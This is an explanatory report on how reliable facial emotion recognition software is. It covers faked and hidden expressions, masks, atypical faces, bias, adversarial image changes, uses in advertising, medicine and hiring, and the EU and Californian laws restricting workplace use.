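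Controlled experiments on deliberately misleading an emotion classifier seem to be rare. But every test on posed faces is also a test of faking, because the people posing probably didn't feel the emotions they showed. If a program labels 96 per cent of posed happy faces as happy, the faking worked 96 per cent of the time.

Holzmann (2026), in *FaceReader programmi täpsus inimemotsioonide tuvastamisel näoilmetest*, a student paper from the University of Tartu, compared posed and hidden expressions using recordings of 108 volunteers. The volunteers acted out an emotion word in one task, exaggerated their reaction to an emotional picture in another, and hid their reaction to such a picture in a third. The table shows how often the program FaceReader returned the intended emotion. The first column gives the program's results, as Holzmann reports them, on the posed clips that Dupré and colleagues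 used in 2020.

| Emotion | Posed clips, 2020 | Acting out a word | Exaggerating a reaction | Hiding a reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 96% | 65% | 30% | 11% |
| Sadness | 85% | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| Surprise | 84% | 26% | 7% | 7% |
| Disgust | 65% | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Anger | 44% | 20% | 13% | 13% |
| Fear | 36% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The volunteers could fake happiness about two times in three, but they hardly ever got FaceReader to report fear. Their results were much worse than those in the 2020 test, possibly because Holzmann analysed only one second of each recording. FaceReader was also about twice as likely to report "happy" for people acting out the word as for people exaggerating a reaction to a pleasant picture.

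When the volunteers hid their reactions, FaceReader classified their expressions as "neutral" 58 or 59 per cent of the time, whichever kind of picture they were looking at. Its other classifications hardly varied with the kind of picture either, so they gave almost no information about it. Holzmann gives an overall accuracy of 14 per cent for this task, the same as guessing among seven categories. That figure includes the neutral pictures, for which "neutral" was correct. For the six emotions alone, accuracy averaged 7 per cent.

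Holzmann didn't analyse what the volunteers felt, so some may have had little emotion to hide. Human judges also struggled, identifying hidden happiness, disgust and fear in these recordings only 16 per cent of the time.

People who suppress an expression leave a camera little to detect, even if some emotion still shows. In *The simultaneous use of Emotional suppression and Situation selection to regulate emotions*, unpleasant pictures raised the activity of people's facial muscles to 151 per cent of its starting level when they reacted freely, but only to 107 per cent when they suppressed their reactions. For pleasant pictures, the figures were 156 and 103 per cent. Electrodes on the skin can register such faint activity, but the person has to agree to wear them. Holzmann cites an experiment in which electrodes detected suppressed reactions better than FaceReader did.

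In 2020 Canon Information Technology, a Chinese subsidiary of the Japanese camera maker, introduced a system that lets only smiling employees enter its Beijing office or book a conference room, according to Nikkei Asia's *China's tech workers pushed to limits by surveillance software*. Newshub's *Canon only allows smiling employees into Chinese office* (2021) reports that printing also requires a smile, and quotes a spokesperson who said the company wanted to encourage a positive atmosphere. Digital Camera World's *Smile for the camera or you can't get into the Canon offices* describes the smile-operated access as one of the system's five modules.

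An employee who dislikes the job can open the smile-activated door with a forced smile. The door is still working correctly, because it only has to detect that the corners of the mouth have moved. The forced smile would make the result misleading if the company used the number of smiles to measure how happy its staff were.

Teh reports in *'Every smile you fake'* that the developers of another Chinese workplace system say it can detect faked smiles. But researchers have mostly tested such detectors on posed smiles and smiles people make while watching films, not on the practised polite smiles of employees.

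### Masks, sunglasses and turned heads

The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a reason to measure how covering part of the face, which engineers call occlusion, affects expression recognition. In *The limitations for expression recognition in computer vision introduced by facial masks*, Abate, Cimmino and colleagues (2022) tested three networks on pictures to which they had digitally added a face mask or a black bar over the eyes. They then trained the networks on covered faces and tested them again. The table gives each network's accuracy.

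| Test | Residual Masking Network | FER-CNNs | Amending Representation Module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered faces | 74% | 63% | 90% |
| Masks | 33% | 32% | 45% |
| Masks, after training on masks | 62% | 54% | 82% |
| Covered eyes | 55% | 46% | 74% |
| Covered eyes, after training on covered eyes | 69% | 57% | 84% |

On average, masks lowered the networks' scores by 39 percentage points and covered eyes lowered them by 18. These scores understate the damage from masks. The third network scored 45 per cent on masked faces, but about 39 per cent of its test pictures show happiness, so a program that always answered "happy" would have done nearly as well.

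Training on masked faces recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy. *Automatic facial emotion recognition at the COVID-19 pandemic time* describes a different system that was also only about 10 per cent less accurate on masked faces than on uncovered ones after its developers improved it. Training on masked faces may make a network less accurate on uncovered ones, but Abate and colleagues didn't report the retrained networks' accuracy on uncovered faces. A shop with both masked and unmasked customers would need a network that can handle both, or another program to decide which network to use.

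Face masks reduce recognition of some emotions much more than others, and the most detailed results come from human observers. In *Face masks impair facial emotion recognition and induce specific emotion confusions*, people recognised 88 per cent of uncovered expressions and 69 per cent of masked ones. Recognition fell by 57 percentage points for disgust, 27 for fear, 22 for sadness, 9 for surprise and 7 for happiness.

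Recognition of disgust drops so much because the mask hides its main signs, a wrinkled nose and a raised upper lip. The tightened eyelids that remain visible also occur in anger. *Masked emotions* cites an experiment in which people mistook disgust for anger in almost 40 per cent of masked faces, compared with 2 per cent of uncovered ones. The improved system from the pandemic made the same mistake and also confused anger with fear and sadness.

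The ranking of the other emotions is less certain. *Masked emotions* cites an experiment in which masks didn't affect recognition of fear. In *How facial masks alter the interaction of gaze direction, head orientation*, recognition fell most for sadness (by about 30 per cent) and improved slightly for neutral faces. The paper suggests that a mask can keep people from reading too much into a neutral face. The experiments used different photographs and answer options, which could explain much of the disagreement.

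*Impact of face masks and sunglasses on emotion recognition in South Koreans* found that sunglasses impaired emotion recognition less than masks did. People recognised 62 per cent of angry faces when they were uncovered, 53 per cent with sunglasses and 42 per cent with masks. For surprise, where sunglasses leave the dropped jaw visible, the figures were 93, 90 and 61 per cent.

Many researchers have simulated covered faces by pasting rectangles over photographs or erasing random patches. In *Rethinking Occlusion in FER*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025) object that these patches look very different from real masks and hands, so networks trained on them may not work well on faces that are really covered. They built a dataset, Occlu-FER, of faces with real obstructions. They also designed a network that takes two extra inputs, the positions of facial landmarks and a map showing which part of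 the face each area of the picture belongs to. The map is meant to stop the network from treating a hand or another person's face as part of the expression.

Zhai and colleagues report that their design outperformed earlier ones on Occlu-FER and on standard collections. It needs more computation because two other networks have to process every picture first. If either network makes a mistake on a covered face, it may pass that mistake on.

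A turned head usually reduces accuracy less than a mask does. In Hu and colleagues' tests, it lowered a specialised network's accuracy by about 5 percentage points and OpenFace 3.0's by less than 2. But OpenFace was less accurate on nearly frontal faces, so a company would have to know how often its cameras film people from the side before it could say which system was better.

The effect of poor light is harder to isolate, because tests such as Küntzler and colleagues' comparison with film stills change many other things along with the lighting. A better lamp or an infrared camera might recover some of the lost accuracy. When the picture is too poor to use, a system can sometimes analyze the voice instead.

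### Faces that move differently

Some people's faces mislead a camera unintentionally. Parkinson's disease often makes the face less mobile, especially in spontaneous expressions. A delighted patient may then look much the same on camera as a healthy person suppressing a smile. If FaceReader classified the patient as it did the volunteers who hid their reactions, it would usually return "neutral".

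Facial palsy weakens or paralyses muscles, often on one side. The shop assistant's score on the smile measurement D_lip, for example, rises from 0.50 to 0.62 when both lip corners move from 25 to 31 millimetres away from the midpoint of her mouth. If only one corner moves, the result is:

D_lip = (31 + 25) ÷ (2 × 50) = 0.56

The measured smile is half as large, even if she is just as pleased. A detector that compares the left and right sides of the face might also label the smile posed. The error could be worse with the emotional form of palsy that Miele and colleagues describe, because those patients' smiles are uneven only when they are felt.

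Botulinum toxin, injected for cosmetic reasons or to prevent migraine, temporarily weakens muscles. Injections between the eyebrows limit AU4, the lowering of the brows, which is part of the prototypical expression of anger in both lists. Injections beside the eyes reduce crow's feet, so a felt Duchenne smile may look merely polite.

Autistic people tend to show facial expressions less often and more briefly, and non-autistic observers can find their expressions harder to interpret. If these observers label the training pictures, a network may learn their mistakes. Adding more pictures of autistic people would not correct this unless the labels were also based on what those people said they felt.

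Display rules can have a similar effect on whole groups. A program set to detect stronger expressions would too often label people "neutral" when they express the same feeling more mildly. Lowering the detection threshold would reduce those errors, but it would also cause more false detections when people are only talking or squinting.

These predictions are based on how the programs work and don't include the size of the errors. Tsangko and colleagues also expect models to do worse on atypical expressions, but their test pictures weren't chosen to measure this.

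One possible defence is to compare each face with a neutral picture of the same person. FaceReader offers this kind of calibration, but Holzmann cites a test in which it raised accuracy on posed clips only from 79 to 80 per cent. It might help more with an unusual resting face, such as one with a permanent frown line, but it can't compensate for a movement the person can't make. It also requires a neutral picture of everyone the system will analyse, which is practical for patients in a clinic but not for passers-by.

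### Race, sex and age

In the Goethe-Institut interview, Hagerty refers to research in which systems consistently rated Black people's faces as angrier than white people's, whatever their expressions. Khan and Stinson's audit seems to show a similar pattern, because among the faces labeled negative, a larger share were smiling for people perceived as Black than for people perceived as white.

Those shares depend partly on how many people in each group were smiling, so they are not error rates. Suppose a network gives a negative label to 10 per cent of smiling faces and half of all other faces, whatever the person's race. In a group of 100 people of whom 50 are smiling, it will give negative labels to 5 smiling faces and 25 others, so smiling faces will receive 17 per cent of the negative labels. If 70 are smiling, the figures are 7 and 15, and the share is 32 per cent. To show that a network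 treats two groups differently, researchers need to compare how often it mislabels smiling faces in each.

The clearest figures on accuracy by sex come from Bian and colleagues, who found that Affdex was about 11 percentage points more accurate on men than on women. With 125 clips of each, a gap at least that large would occur by chance in about one test in 16 even if the program were equally accurate on both. The result is a reason to test more women, but it is too uncertain to establish the size of the difference.

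Age has a clearer effect, at least for children. The networks that Hallmen, Kampa and André tested improved markedly after the researchers adjusted them to children's faces, but the improvement didn't carry over to other datasets.

Wrinkles and sagging skin in older people could also mislead a program, because they can resemble movements such as lowered lip corners. A program that analyzes only one picture can't tell whether a line is permanent. A human coder would check the starting frame of a video. Software could do the same, but it would need a moment when the person's face was at rest.

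### Adversarial changes and filters

An adversarial change is a small alteration to an image, calculated to make a network give a wrong answer. People may not notice it. It works because a network combines evidence from thousands of pixels, so tiny changes to each pixel can have a large effect if they all push the answer in the same direction.

Suppose a network is 99 per cent sure that a face is happy and gives the remaining 1 per cent to "neutral". The picture is 48 pixels square, so it has 2,304 pixels. If a change to each pixel shifts the difference between the two scores by just 0.002 towards "neutral", the total shift is:

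2,304 × 0.002 = 4.6

With the softmax function, a shift of 4.6 divides the odds of "happy" by e^4.6, or about 100, so its probability falls from 99 per cent to about 50. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically adding up to only √2,304 × 0.002, or about 0.1, which would barely affect the result. A system can therefore handle a grainy picture well and still be vulnerable to a much fainter pattern designed to fool it. Real networks are more complicated than a single sum, but the same effect helps to explain why they are vulnerable.

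To fool a classifier by editing an image, a person must be able to change the image before the classifier processes it. Someone uploading a photograph can do this, but an employee standing in front of a company's door camera cannot. Patterns printed on glasses or stickers can sometimes fool image classifiers without any editing, but they have to keep working as the head turns and the light changes. A pattern calculated for one network may also fail on another.

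The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers add altered pictures with their correct labels to the training data. In general image recognition, this makes networks harder to fool, but it takes more computing power and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Developers can also blur or compress images to remove faint patterns, but this could erase some of the evidence of weak expressions, which may consist of little more than a shallow wrinkle.

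Filters on phones and video calls change the face more visibly. A filter that smooths the skin can erase the lines that help coders and software detect movements such as lowered brows, even if the user only wanted to look younger. Other filters alter the expression, for instance by raising the lip corners. A program may then correctly describe the expression in the filtered picture, even though the person never made it.

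People can use such changes to protect their privacy. A filter that gives everyone a neutral expression would hide an employee's reactions from monitoring software, but also from her colleagues on the call. An adversarial change could mislead the software while leaving her expression visible to colleagues, though it might stop working when the employer updated the system.

Other privacy tools keep the expression but hide the person's identity. Azari and colleagues used a similar technique to transfer students' facial movements to synthetic faces. This makes the person harder to recognise, but software can still analyse the expression, apart from any movement lost in the transfer.

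## What can these systems be trusted to do?

Emotion recognition systems are most dependable at measuring how a face moved. They are less dependable at predicting what onlookers would say about the expression or inferring what the person feels, and least dependable at judging whether someone is honest or would be good at a job. Each of these tasks requires more assumptions than the one before, and a system that passes a test of one may still fail at the next.

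| What the user wants to know | A real use | Ground truth for a test | Reason to fake | Cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How did the face move? | Measuring smiles in research on depression | Trained FACS coders | Irrelevant, since a fake smile is still a movement | A poor measurement |
| What would onlookers say? | Describing faces to blind people | Several observers who see the same scene | Usually weak | An awkward moment |
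| What does the person feel? | Testing advertisements | The person's own report at the time | Weak for paid viewers, strong for employees | A bad advertisement, or an unfair appraisal |
| Is the person honest, or right for the job? | Scoring video interviews | Independent proof of who lied, or later job performance | Strong | A lost job, or a false accusation |

A test also has to include the kind of people the system will analyse. A hospital that treats Parkinson's disease can't rely on a smile detector tested only on healthy students. Even a system that only measures facial movement has to be tested on each action unit separately, because software detects some units much less reliably than others.

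Matching observers' judgement is enough for some uses, such as Microsoft's Seeing AI, an app that describes the user's surroundings aloud. A blind user who asks how a friend looks wants roughly what a sighted companion would say. The companion might also be wrong about the friend's feelings, and the user can ask the friend. An employer's use of the same software to decide who was unhappy at work would require much better evidence.

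### Averages over many viewers

Advertising research is one of the best uses for inferring feelings from faces, because a company wants to know how an audience responds and doesn't need to be right about any one viewer. In *Predicting Ad Liking and Purchase Intent* (2015), McDuff and colleagues collected more than 12,000 webcam recordings of 1,223 people watching 170 advertisements, about 70 for each advertisement. Software found few expressions in the individual recordings, but the combined responses showed clear patterns over time. The researchers' model would rank a well-liked advertisement above a less-liked one about 85 per cent of the time.

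The ground truth was viewers' own reports of what they liked, and viewers had little reason to fake a smile. A company could also just ask viewers what they liked, as the researchers did. The recordings are most useful for showing when people reacted, which a rating at the end can't show.

Averaging works because random errors partly cancel out. If the typical random error for one viewer is σ, the typical error of an average over n viewers is:

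σ ÷ √n

A random error of 20 points on a 100-point scale shrinks to 2 points when ratings are averaged over 100 viewers, and to 0.2 over 10,000. But if the program rates everyone 10 points too high, the average will also be 10 points too high, however many people watch.

Affdex's results on spontaneous clips show how serious this can be. It labelled 94 per cent of the happiness clips happy, along with 42.5 per cent of the others. If h is the share of viewers who are really happy, the share it would label happy at those rates is:

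0.94 × h + 0.425 × (1 − h)

For an advertisement that pleases 20 per cent of viewers, the estimate is 53 per cent. The typical random error is about 5 points with 100 viewers and half a point with 10,000, so the larger audience would make the company more confident in a figure that is far too high.

Comparisons between advertisements can still be correct despite this kind of error. A second advertisement that pleased 40 per cent of viewers would score 63 per cent, so the company would still choose the right one. But suppose the first advertisement makes many people smile with embarrassment, which raises its false-alarm rate to 60 per cent. It would then score 67 per cent, and the company would choose it instead. To detect this, the company would have to ask some viewers of each advertisement what they felt and use their answers to estimate the error rates.

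### One patient over time

Comparing a person with their own earlier recordings removes some systematic errors. If permanent lines make a patient's brow look lower than it is, the program makes the same error, b, at every visit, and it disappears from the difference between two visits:

(second measurement + b) − (first measurement + b) = second measurement − first measurement

For *Nonverbal Social Withdrawal in Depression*, Girard and colleagues (2014) filmed patients in a series of clinical interviews during their treatment. Human coders and software both measured the patients' facial movements. When symptoms were severe, patients moved their heads less, and they raised their lip corners (AU12) and lowered them (AU15) less. The coders and the software found similar changes.

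A decline in smiling (AU12) is no surprise. But AU15, which pulls the lip corners down, is part of the prototypical expression of sadness, so a program that labeled it "sad" could have made recovering patients appear to be getting worse. The researchers avoided this mistake by comparing the measured movements directly with the severity of the illness.

This approach fails if the error changes between visits, for instance because the clinic buys a new camera or a patient starts a drug that stiffens the face. A clinic would also need to know how often the measurements miss a relapse in an individual patient, which a pattern across a group doesn't establish. Until it knows this, the measurements could give a doctor a reason to ask more questions, but they couldn't replace the interview.

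### Job interviews

HireVue, an American company, sells software that employers use to record and score job interviews. The scores were once based partly on applicants' facial movements. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained about the company to the US Federal Trade Commission. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis from new assessments. It said that software had become better at analysing what applicants said, and that the visual data no longer added much.

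That is a commercial judgement about how useful the face was, and HireVue could make it without settling any scientific dispute. It is still informative because the company had interview data and an incentive to keep any feature that improved its predictions.

To validate such a score, an employer would have to hire some applicants without regard to it and compare their later performance with their scores. An employer who hires only high scorers never finds out how the others would have done. The test would also have to include applicants who had practised for the software, since anyone who learns that smiling raises the score will smile more. And it would need enough people with facial palsy, autism or other differences in expression to show whether the score is fair to them. If many employers buy the same program, one error can keep the same applicant from getting several jobs.

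### The Melissa Lucio case

People also infer guilt from someone's demeanour without software. In 2008 a Texas jury convicted Melissa Lucio of the capital murder of her two-year-old daughter, Mariah Alvarez, who had died the year before. Lucio said that Mariah had fallen down a flight of stairs, but prosecutors argued that she had died from abuse. According to InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), a Texas Ranger testified at the trial that Lucio's lowered head and averted gaze were signs of guilt.

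As with scowls and anger, looking down is evidence of guilt only if guilty parents do it more often than innocent ones. An innocent mother whose child has just died may look down from grief, exhaustion or fear of the police. Officers can't reliably learn from experience how often that happens, because they often don't find out for certain which suspects were innocent.

The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals halted Lucio's execution in 2022, two days before it was due. InternetUA reports that a statement by Barrett and colleagues helped. They had concluded that nobody can determine feelings or guilt from a facial expression. It is unclear how much the statement influenced the court. *Lower court's findings on Melissa Lucio's innocence struck down* (Runnels, 2026) explains that the judges ordered a review of other matters, including new scientific evidence about whether only abuse could have caused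 Mariah's injuries. Lucio's lawyers also argued that prosecutors had withheld evidence that favoured her.

In 2024 Arturo Nelson, the judge from the original trial, found Lucio "actually innocent" and recommended overturning her sentence. The appeals court rejected his findings on 24 September 2026, with four of its nine judges dissenting. The majority wrote that the findings reflected only Lucio's interpretation of the evidence. It also ruled that she had not shown that prosecutors withheld evidence that could have changed the verdict (Ardary, 2026, *Texas court rejects death row inmate Melissa Lucio’s bid for new trial*). Judge David Newell, who dissented, pointed out that the prosecutors had conceded withholding material evidence.

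The ruling leaves Lucio, who is 58, on death row. Vertuno (2026) reports in *Texas appeals court rejects ruling of innocence for woman on death row* that her lawyers said they would turn to the federal courts. The dispute is now mainly about the injuries and the withheld evidence, so even a final decision may not settle whether the Ranger's testimony had any value.

### Microsoft's withdrawal and workplace monitoring

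In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw emotion recognition from Azure Face, its commercial service for analysing faces. It closed the feature to new customers at once and gave existing ones a year to stop using it. The main reasons it gave were that scientists don't agree on what emotions are, that inferences from faces may not carry over between uses, regions and groups of people, and that the technology raises privacy concerns. Microsoft kept the capability for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI.

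Microsoft also withdrew Azure's estimates of age, gender and several other attributes, including whether a person was smiling. Software can detect smiles fairly well, so poor accuracy can't have been the only reason. Emotion estimates are still available, because anyone can now show a photograph to a general AI model and ask how the person feels.

In October 2022 the UK Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, warned organisations about "emotion analysis" technologies. It called them immature and said they might never work. It had not yet seen one that complied with data protection law, and it was concerned about discrimination. It did not ban the technologies, but it said it would expect companies to justify using them.

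Companies remain interested in collecting data on how people feel at work. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (August 2026) names Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta among them and cites patent records. A patent shows that a company wanted to protect an idea, but many patented ideas never become products, so these records can't show how many employees companies monitor.

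Workplace monitoring combines most of the problems in the table. Employees have a strong reason to look cheerful and may not want to tell a manager that they are miserable, so the employer seldom has an honest report of their feelings to check the software against. If the results affect pay or promotion, employees have more to lose from an error than the company does.

### The European Union's ban

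The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers both selling and using such systems. Large companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act's reasons are in an introductory passage, the European Commission's *Recital 44*. It says that expressions of emotion vary between cultures and situations, and even within one person over time, and that the systems suffer from "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". These three shortcomings closely match three of the conditions that Barrett and colleagues set for inferring emotions from faces. The recital adds that the systems are intrusive and may discriminate, and that employees and students have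 less power than those who would monitor them.

The scientific objections apply just as much in a shop or at a border as in an office. Lawmakers limited the ban to work and education because of the imbalance of power in those settings.

In February 2025 the European Commission issued its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, with detailed advice on how to interpret the ban. The guidelines aren't binding, but they contain many examples.

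| Use | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| A supermarket tracks whether its staff are happy | Yes |
| A supermarket looks for customers about to commit a robbery, without tracking staff | No |
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger | Yes |
| A call centre tracks its customers' anger | No |
| An employer uses emotion recognition in recruitment | Yes |
| A broadcaster counts how often its newsreaders smile | No |
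| A system infers from a lack of smiles that an employee is unhappy | Yes |
| A system detects that a driver is tired | No |
| A person chooses to use a language app that recognises emotions | No |
| A college requires its students to use that app | Yes |

The ban applies only to inferences from biometric data. Under the guidelines' broad definition, this includes faces, voices, gait, heartbeats and typing rhythms, but not the content of a written message. The workplace includes cars, shops and video calls, and the ban protects volunteers and job applicants as well as employees.

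The examples about smiling follow the distinction between measuring a movement and inferring a feeling. Under the guidelines, a door that opens when an employee smiles would probably not count as emotion recognition. If the employer used the door's records to work out who was unhappy, the ban would apply, even though the camera and software were the same. An inspector would need to know how the employer used the results. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* also describes the definition as not entirely straightforward.

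Employers can't avoid the ban by relabelling an emotion as an attitude, because identifying an "angry attitude" is emotion recognition under the guidelines. Software that predicts only how staff come across to customers might fall under the ban for the same reason, even if its developer claimed nothing about what the staff feel.

The supermarket robbery example is harder to defend scientifically. Inferring that a stranger intends to commit a crime requires more evidence than inferring that an employee is happy, yet this ban covers only the inference about the employee. The guidelines do require safeguards for customers, and other laws still apply.

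### Medical and safety exceptions

The Commission interprets both exceptions narrowly. For therapy, an employer or school may use only products approved as medical devices. A system that helps autistic employees or students, or makes work more accessible to people who are blind or deaf, can qualify. General monitoring of stress or well-being does not qualify, nor does software meant to detect burnout or depression at work.

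Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud doesn't count. An employer could measure the anxiety of someone operating dangerous machinery, but could not use the results to assess that person's performance. The employer must also check whether a less intrusive method would work. The guidelines also allow emotion recognition in personal training, for instance for call centre staff, if the results don't reach the human resources department or affect the person's job.

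These limits address misuse more directly than accuracy. An anxiety detector for machine operators could comply with the rules about purpose and privacy and still miss an operator who is about to panic. Its developer would have to test it on people doing that work and compare its alerts with the operators' own reports and with actual incidents.

### Duties for other uses in the EU

Emotion recognition outside work and education is legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk. Developers will have to manage risks, test accuracy and make human oversight possible, among other duties. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category of system.

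A system already on the market by then will generally have to meet the high-risk requirements only if its design later changes significantly, so a shop could keep using an old system on its customers for years without meeting them. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The amendment did not weaken the ban, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows the original wording still in place. The separate duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is analysing them was not delayed either. It has applied since 2 August 2026, the starting date that COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives for the Act's transparency rules. Knowing about the camera lets a customer leave or object, but it also lets anyone who wants to mislead the system fake a smile.

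### California's 2026 law

California adopted a narrower ban on 30 September 2026. The text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to recognise or predict employees' emotional states. It also forbids them to collect data from employees' nervous systems. California laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

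An analysis of an earlier version of the law for the California State Assembly called the practices it targeted "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable". That version allowed surveillance tools for safety only if they didn't use AI to infer emotions. The final text drops this condition, so an employer may be able to defend emotion recognition as a safety measure. The law doesn't define safety as narrowly as the EU guidelines do.

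The Californian law defines an employee as someone an employer employs, so it may not protect job applicants. Its penalty is up to $500 per violation, which would matter little to a large company unless a court counted each monitored employee as a separate violation, rather than the whole monitoring programme as one.
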